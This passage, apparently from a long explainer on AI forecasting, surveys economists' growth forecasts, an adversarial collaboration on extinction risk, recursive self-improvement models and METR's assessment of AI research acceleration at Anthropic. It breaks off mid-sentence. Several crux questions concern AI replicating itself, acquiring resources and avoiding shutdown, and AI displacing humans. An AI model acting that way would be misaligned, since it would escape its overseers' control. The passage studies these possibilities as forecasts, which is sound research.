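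All of these results describe systems that are now old. The economic theory of the "productivity J-curve" predicts a slow start even for a technology that later proves transformative, because firms must spend time and money reorganising before measured productivity rises. Flat productivity statistics are therefore consistent with both the early stage of a revolution and no revolution at all. Sarma and colleagues suspect that nobody can settle the diffusion crux until real firms and regulators are dealing with much more capable systems.

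In the meantime, a survey can at least separate what people believe about AI from what they believe about the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey that did this between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and about 400 members of the public.

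Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

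A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Respondents also forecast the economy twice, once taking everything into account and once on the assumption that a given scenario came true. The medians for annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) were:

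| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, everything considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, everything considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The median economist expects machines that beat people at most tasks to raise growth by about one percentage point. In the same scenario, economists expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. These are large changes, but each has a historical parallel.

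Karger and colleagues divided the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy into two parts, one due to different beliefs about how fast AI will progress and one due to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do. They found that the second part was larger, and that people within each group differed more than the groups did from one another.

Economists' growth forecasts can differ more because they disagree about the effect of the rapid scenario than because they disagree about its probability. The middle half of economists put the chance of the scenario between 7% and 20%. If it would add one percentage point to growth, that range changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. But if two economists both give the scenario a 14% chance, and one thinks it would add one point while the other thinks five, their expected growth rates differ by 0.56 points.

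Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that forecasters largely agree about the economics and disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive. Some of the published work fits this. Daron Acemoglu expects modest AI that firms adopt in the near term to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models in which AI can automate both production and research, and growth keeps accelerating. They might accept much of each other's reasoning if they were discussing the same kind of AI.

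The survey doesn't entirely refute Cunningham, because its scenarios stop in 2030 but some of its forecasts run to 2050. Two respondents can agree about AI in 2030 and expect very different AI in 2045. If one then forecasts 3% growth and the other 10%, they seem to disagree about economics when they may disagree about capability. The survey also took about eight hours, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts the team contacted completed it. The finding is good evidence that economists who agreed about AI in 2030 would still make very different forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about why.

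### How fast would AI improve after reaching human level?

People use "takeoff" for two things. Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls the takeoff fast if this takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or longer. Paul Christiano measures economic growth. In his slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would bring far faster growth than anything in the Chicago survey's table.

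Those who expect a gradual takeoff argue that AI will help a little with AI research before it helps a lot. They expect each improvement to reach the market and have visible effects before the next arrives, which would give governments some time to respond. Those who expect a rapid takeoff think AI could do most of the research inside a laboratory, where years of progress might take months and outsiders would see little of it. A third group expects hardware, data or diminishing returns to slow progress even after AI has taken over the research, so superintelligence might still be a decade or more away.

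The most direct evidence would be the share of research at leading laboratories that AI already does. Sarma and colleagues point out that even this could mislead, because a laboratory might need more and more automation just to maintain its present pace. Laboratories also keep their productivity data private, and their staff have reasons to exaggerate what AI contributes. Evidence could help resolve this question fairly soon, but only if companies share it with a regulator or other independent body.

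### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The eleven people in the worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended some of them.

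The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The question is about risk, but people's answers depend partly on how soon they expect very capable AI.

Participants debated on a private forum and met a member of the other group by video every two weeks. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them credited how governments and the public were responding to AI rather than anything the sceptics had told them.

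Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a closing survey, each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group did itself.

### What a crux is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. To compare them, Rosenberg and colleagues needed a measure that accounted for how likely each event was. The sceptics, for example, would have raised their estimate to 1.3% if AI caused two large disasters in quick succession. But they gave this only a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from waiting to see whether it happened.

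The value of information measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer to a question. Call the event in the crux C and the catastrophe U. Then

value = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

where D measures how far a new probability q lies from an old probability p:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is zero if the answer changes nothing, and it grows as the belief moves. In one of the study's examples, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will go up to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will go down to 15.7%. For her, the value of the question is

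0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0104

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score about 0.50 for her on the same scale, so the question gives her about 2% of the information that certainty would. That is fairly good, and similar to the worried group's typical score for its best questions.

A second measure shows whether an answer would bring two people closer together. For two probabilities p and q, the study measures disagreement as

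(p − q) × (ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)))

The question that did best on this measure was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by the end of 2030, that leading AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, the figures were:

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (worried) | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement on the study's scale |
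|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.13 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.60 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.92 |

Blake gave the event a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, and the study combined these into 22%. The expected disagreement afterwards is 0.22 × 1.60 + 0.78 × 0.92, or about 1.07, roughly 5% less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a gap shrinking from 22.7 points to 21.48.

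Even this small gain comes from the case in which evaluators don't find these abilities and Yael becomes a little less worried. If they did find them, Yael and Blake would disagree more, because Yael would react much more strongly.

Some famous tests of capability turned out to be even less useful for settling the disagreement. One question asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or one of a few comparable problems, by 2030. The median worried participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%, and it happened in 2026. Going by their 2023 answers, such a result would hardly change their disagreement about risk, leaving the sceptics' estimate at about 0.12% and the worried group's at about 20%.

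The study was small, and chance could explain much of the ranking among the weaker questions. Participants also considered each event separately, so several surprises together might change more minds than the figures suggest.

### Where evidence runs out

The two groups came much closer to agreeing when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when, if ever, AI would cause at least one of several disasters, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being.

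| When the first such disaster happens | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The worried group put the chance of disaster within a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. This convergence is partly due to the wider definition of disaster. By 2100, the worried group's final median was more than 160 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe, but less than five times theirs for the longer list of disasters.

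Both groups also gave a chance of about 90% that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Yet the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics thought that the last few per cent of tasks might need humans for a long time, that physical abilities would lag behind, and that people might choose not to deploy such systems widely. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what happens after AI becomes very capable, which is a question of diffusion and takeoff more than of capability.

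Part of the disagreement predated any argument about AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see a demonstration. No benchmark result can show which starting point is right, although enough evidence would eventually outweigh either.

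The groups also trusted different people, which caused a similar problem. For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If most of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, the median worried participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%, while most sceptics wouldn't change theirs at all.

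Other disagreements are about values, and better forecasts can't settle them. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. People who disagree about the probability may therefore still want the same precautions.

### What opponents agree on

In July 2025, a workshop brought together people from opposite sides of the debate to look for strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. The result was *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and their opponents Narayanan and Kapoor, with Nicholas Carlini as organiser.

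Most of what the two sides agree on concerns "strong AGI", their term for systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until such systems exist, and that things would not be normal at all if someone built and deployed them within the next decade.

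Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* mainly about how anyone would develop strong AGI. They think it would need a long process of learning from the real world, which no laboratory can speed up. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research.

Both sides thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would have been much surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that high scores are weak evidence that a system can replace a worker, and they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but considers it smaller, especially for tests of AI research.

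Some of this common ground no longer holds. The Asterisk statement predicted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. By November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues thought a comparable system might well exist before 2028. The Navier–Stokes proof is mathematics rather than experimental science, but it is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the prediction about scientific discovery.

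The agreement on policy depends less on dates. All the authors think that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that today's systems should not have autonomous control of anything critical, such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and governments to employ people who can follow the technology.

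They also agree that rapid, secret improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous, although only *AI 2027* expects AI research by AI to lead to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think that outside bottlenecks would prevent it. But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI does begin to improve itself.

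## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

The forecasts in which superhuman AI arrives soonest depend on a feedback loop. AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments. If this helps them build better AI, the better AI will help them more, and progress could keep accelerating even without more researchers or chips. But improvements tend to get harder to find, which could slow progress again even if AI did all the work.

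A short equation shows which quantities decide between these outcomes, but nobody has measured them well enough to tell which outcome will happen. Some direct evidence about the loop has come from inside one company since November 2026, and forecasters disagree about how much it proves.

### How the loop works

Suppose a company's engineers ask a model to write and test fifty variations on a training method. One variation reaches the same performance with 10% less computing power. The company uses it to train its next model, so the same chips produce a more capable system. That system writes better experiments than the last one, and the cycle repeats.

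The early part of this cycle has already changed a lot. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that its model Claude wrote much of the newer code. It says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Code is also only one part of research. Someone has to choose which experiments to run, the experiments need chips, and most ideas fail.

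Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep improving at a steady rate. In AI, the computing power needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. But laboratories were hiring more researchers and buying more chips throughout that period.

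People often call the loop "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), but they don't agree on what the term covers. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors observe that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that needs no humans. The paper avoids this ambiguity by focusing on "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even though the supply of human labour and computing power stays the same.

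Full automation doesn't guarantee such an acceleration, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Progress will slow, even with no humans involved, if each generation of machines makes the next improvement harder to find by more than it adds to research ability.

### The standard equation

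Economists have long used a simple model of innovation that fits the loop well:

dA/dt = c · A · R^λ · A^(−β)

- A is software efficiency. If A doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising at time t.
- R is research effort, whether it comes from people or AI.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling R makes progress about 52% faster, because 2^0.6 is 1.52. It doesn't make progress twice as fast, since researchers duplicate some of each other's work.
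- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the rate of growth by about 29%.
- c is a constant that sets the initial speed.

With a fixed team of human researchers, R stays the same and every doubling of A takes longer than the last. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that R rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Putting A in place of R gives

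dA/dt = c · A · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now has two effects on the growth rate. The extra research effort multiplies it by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ/β exceeds 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 6 months and r stands for 2^(β−λ), the time for ten doublings is

6 × (1 − r^10)/(1 − r) months

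Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient. With λ fixed at 0.6, a modest change in β has a large effect on how long they take:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 7% shorter | The same | 11% longer |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| All ten doublings | About 45 months | 60 months | About 100 months |

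When β is 0.5, doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 90 months. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion strictly, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Real machines can't do that, so the equation must stop being accurate at some point, but it doesn't show when.

Two forecasters could agree on everything except β and still give dates more than four years apart for the same thousandfold improvement. They couldn't easily settle the disagreement with data, because estimating β requires knowing how much research effort went into past improvements and how large each improvement was, and laboratories publish little about either.

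### What the equation leaves out

The most important omission is computing power for experiments. If researchers have only enough chips to test five ideas each, one with a hundred ideas learns about as much as one with ten.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. "Compute" here means the computing power available for research. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%.

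If research effort in the equation combines labour and computing power in this way, and only labour grows with A, the condition for acceleration becomes 0.55 × λ > β. With λ at 0.6, the left side is 0.33, so progress no longer accelerates when β = 0.5. Each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last, and ten doublings take about 108 months instead of 45.

That calculation is probably too pessimistic. Companies keep buying chips, and more efficient software reduces the computing power that some experiments need. A laboratory with abundant AI labour could also turn to research that needs more thought and fewer experiments.

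Cunningham and colleagues list other possible bottlenecks, including high-quality data, the computing power needed to run AI researchers, and tasks that require judgement AI lacks. The parameters may also change over time. Progress might accelerate for two years and then run into one of these limits.

The equation can also make a takeoff look too slow, because it leaves out the moment when AI takes over the research. If this change multiplied research effort by ten overnight, then with λ = 0.6, progress would immediately become about four times as fast. With β = 0.75, each later doubling would take longer than the one before, but ten doublings would still take about 25 months instead of 100. An acceleration that eventually slows down could therefore still change AI a great deal in the first two years.

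This also makes it hard to infer λ/β from a speed-up today, because progress can accelerate as AI takes over more of the research, whether the ratio is above or below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt to check whether the loop was already self-sustaining. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimated that, for the loop to sustain itself, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggested about 9% since the launch of coding agents, though the figure was rising. The two authors writing for METR call this link, from better AI to faster software progress, the most uncertain in the model, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

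### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a more detailed model of the same loop. The model, which the AI Futures Project uses in its forecasts, divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", which could replace a company's entire coding staff. To predict when it would arrive, the original version extrapolated METR's measurements of time horizon (the length of task that AI can complete) to a guess at the length an automated coder would need. It slowed the trend to allow for slower growth in chips, investment and staff, and sped it up to allow for AI's help with research.

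The second stage concerns "research taste", the ability to choose a promising direction, pick the right experiment and learn from the result. It ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches the best human's. The third stage runs from there to top-expert-dominating AI and superintelligence.

Taste matters so much in this model because chips are scarce. Once AI writes all the code, writing it faster helps less and less, since experiments have to wait for computing power. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of capabilities quicker than the last. In others, ideas get harder to find faster than taste improves, and the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips.

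The older arguments about takeoff mostly lacked numbers of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff and Paul Christiano for a slow one, largely from general reasoning about intelligence and economic growth. People who build a simulation have to put a probability on each outcome, but they may not trust the result. In December 2025, Lifland's version gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years. He raised this to 60% for his own forecast, mainly because the model left out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy.

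The authors took only some of the parameters from data and guessed the rest. A simpler version shows how much the guesses can matter. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used the amount AI was speeding up programmers to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. They call this speed-up "uplift", so a programmer who works twice as fast has an uplift of 2. They assumed that uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, doubles at a constant rate.

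Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part that AI adds (the uplift minus 1) must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028 for the automated coder.

But METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 earlier in the year. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the uplift was nevertheless 1.2 in August, the automated coder would arrive a year later than forecast, in about May 2029. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would make Kokotajlo's date earlier, at about November 2027.

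### What METR found at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

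The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

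Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that progress in public models alone could look like a single jump with the release of Mythos, followed by a return to the usual pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much less plausible, which strengthens the case that progress is accelerating.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although it thought other factors had played a part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Yet AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, and researchers at Anthropic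 had seen only "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said was to avoid helping its competitors. METR could list the kinds of evidence removed, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but couldn't publish the numbers.

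Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might welcome a report that its technology was improving quickly, but Anthropic's chief executive was also calling on the industry to slow down.

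METR's finding is much better evidence than a company's own announcement, since outsiders saw the internal data and chose how to analyse it. The 80% figure is the weakest part, because the public has almost no way to test METR's judgement of the cause, though it can compare growth in benchmark scores with growth at other companies.

### Did the same thing happen at OpenAI in 2024?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments by a pseudonymous writer, responds to METR's findings with a different explanation. The pace of progress at the frontier of the Epoch index roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. The pace of progress in Anthropic's models did not roughly double until late 2025.

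AI agents weren't good enough in 2024 to help much, so nobody credits them with that year's break. Anthropic may simply have scaled up the same kind of training a year later. If so, two companies benefited from one important new method at different times, and METR has mistaken the method's later use at Anthropic for a feedback loop.

This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, and it fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. It would also mean that a company can keep up a faster pace for many months, as OpenAI apparently did, without a growing contribution from AI. But METR's judgement concerned why progress was *still* fast in autumn 2026, and it rested on evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't see. Both causes could have contributed. The public data fit either explanation, which is a good reason to put less weight on the 80%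 than on the doubling itself.

### From a faster pace to a date

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Capabilities grow partly because companies use more computing power for training and partly because their software improves. If each accounts for half of normal progress, and training computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If software normally accounts for two thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

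Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments stays on trend, tripling the pace takes nine times as much effective labour and doubling it takes four times as much, because the pace rises with the square root of labour. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten, because a faster pace uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about 12, in informal emoji polls.

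An uplift of ten means that each researcher gets through ten days' work in a day, which is worth much more than having ten others to help. If AI keeps improving, researchers will speed up further, and Cotra's simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Lifland and colleagues also treated METR's assessment as the most important new evidence. They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before, roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

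They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
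| Use Tom Davidson's simple takeoff model, assuming that software progress can accelerate by itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

They used these results in forecasting that, without a deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, and that top-expert-dominating AI had a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

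The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from Anthropic and so are not fully independent. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their productivity, or if 2026 was an unusually good year for the company, several of the dates will be too early.

One weakness of the February 2027 date is that it must rest on very few simulations. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different parameters, and this forecast uses only those that matched METR's finding. In a typical one of these, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher at the company in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's report that AI couldn't yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave a later date.

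A result that a model considered very unlikely can also mean that the model is wrong. Suppose that, before November, someone had put a 10% chance on the AI Futures Model being badly wrong, and thought that in this case a speed-up of 1.7 was 30% likely. If the model was sound, the speed-up had a 4% chance. Once it happens, the chance that the model is badly wrong rises to

(0.10 × 0.30)/(0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.04) ≈ 0.45

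The prior numbers here are invented, but anyone who gave the model a similar level of trust in August should have trusted it less in November. Lifland and colleagues looked for their mistake and had several candidates, but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations don't have this problem, and most still point to 2027.

### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter *Beyond Imitation*, first published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. Just over two weeks after METR published its assessment, he explained in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) why he had grown uncomfortable with that position.

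One reason was that METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. On Greenblatt's formula, a company with twice as much computing power for experiments as its past trend would predict makes progress 1.24 times as fast, without any help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly did increase its computing power for experiments, because a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas worth testing should give them more chips. In his later post, he calculated that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

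Supporters of METR's figure could reply that AI still deserves the credit if Anthropic bought or reassigned those chips because AI had made its researchers more productive. That might be a fair account of 2026, but the need for extra chips matters a lot for a forecast, because software can improve itself quickly while a data centre takes years to build. A feedback loop that needs more chips in each cycle can't outpace the supply of chips for long.

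Tadepalli also doubts that researchers have sped up as much as they think. In his explainer he used an uplift of 7, well below the 12 that staff reported. He now points out that if the uplift were 7, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. The 98% figure assumes that making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 (7²) times as many people. By the same formula, the company should also prefer losing 91% of its computing power for experiments to losing those models.

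OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this sort. The median researcher would have given up about 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%.

The comparison isn't quite fair to METR, because OpenAI's researchers weren't choosing between AI and no AI. GPT-5.2 could already help with research, so their answers leave out whatever it contributed. They also work at a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher. Still, the two companies would have to differ greatly to explain the gap between 1.3 and 10, and people probably find it easier to judge what they would give up than to estimate how many times more productive AI makes them.

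He also sees support in Google DeepMind's recovery. Its models had fallen well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, then largely caught up in autumn 2026. If better internal models were the main source of faster progress, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. But he admits that this evidence is indirect, because the companies' unreleased models may still be far apart.

His most basic objection is that a superhuman AI researcher isn't yet an AI that outperforms top lawyers, surgeons or diplomats. METR studied research on AI, so this objection would stand even if METR were right about everything at Anthropic. Many people with long timelines believe that surpassing experts in such fields depends on data from outside AI research, which might take a long time to collect. An AI researcher can find out within hours whether a change to a program worked, but it may take years to find out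 whether a legal strategy or a new treatment did, and greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make courts decide or patients recover sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, and "broad" ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. A feedback loop might push narrow capabilities far ahead of broad ones. The AI Futures Model converts research ability to general ability in a way its authors describe as very rough. Its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 therefore has considerably more evidence behind it than its forecast of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

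Lifland and colleagues could answer that a superhuman AI researcher would be very good at finding ways to learn from less data, because this is the kind of problem AI researchers work on. That may be true, but none of Anthropic's measurements so far are relevant to it.

### What these models can and cannot settle

A model of the loop is most useful for finding beliefs that don't fit together. On Tadepalli's calculation, nobody can consistently hold all of the following:

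- Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace.
- AI makes its researchers about 1.3 times as fast.
- Its computing power for experiments has grown no faster than before.
- It hasn't adopted any important new training method.

With an uplift of 1.3 and nothing else changed, progress would be only about a tenth faster. Cotra rejects the low uplift, Tadepalli rejects the assumption about computing power, and nostalgebraist suspects a change in training. Anyone who thinks that benchmarks exaggerate the improvement can reject the doubling instead. Using the model, these people can investigate four separate claims rather than argue broadly about whether an intelligence explosion has begun, and Anthropic already has records that bear on most of those claims.

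The models also show which further assumptions an argument about takeoff needs. In these models, full automation of AI research leads to a takeoff only if λ/β is above 1 or the initial jump in effort is large enough. Someone who argues against a takeoff because ideas will get harder to find still has to explain why they will get harder faster than AI gets better at finding them.

Simulation cannot supply the missing measurements, however. Running a model ten thousand times with guessed parameters shows what the guesses imply, but the resulting smooth curve can look far more precise than the guesses. Simulation also cannot reveal that the model leaves out a mechanism. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the AI Futures Model less on the speed of takeoff than on timelines, because takeoff is poorly understood and has had very little attention.

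Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would be most useful for laboratories to publish: how quickly their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The spending figures would settle much of the dispute between METR and Tadepalli. Forecasters would still need results from fields such as medicine and law to tell whether an AI that excels at AI research will also excel there.

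## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

A model of the feedback loop can reveal inconsistent beliefs, but it can't show whether the people who hold them predict well. A track record could show that, as it does for weather forecasters predicting tomorrow's rain. Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, so anyone choosing between forecasters has to judge them on something else.

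### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 90%:

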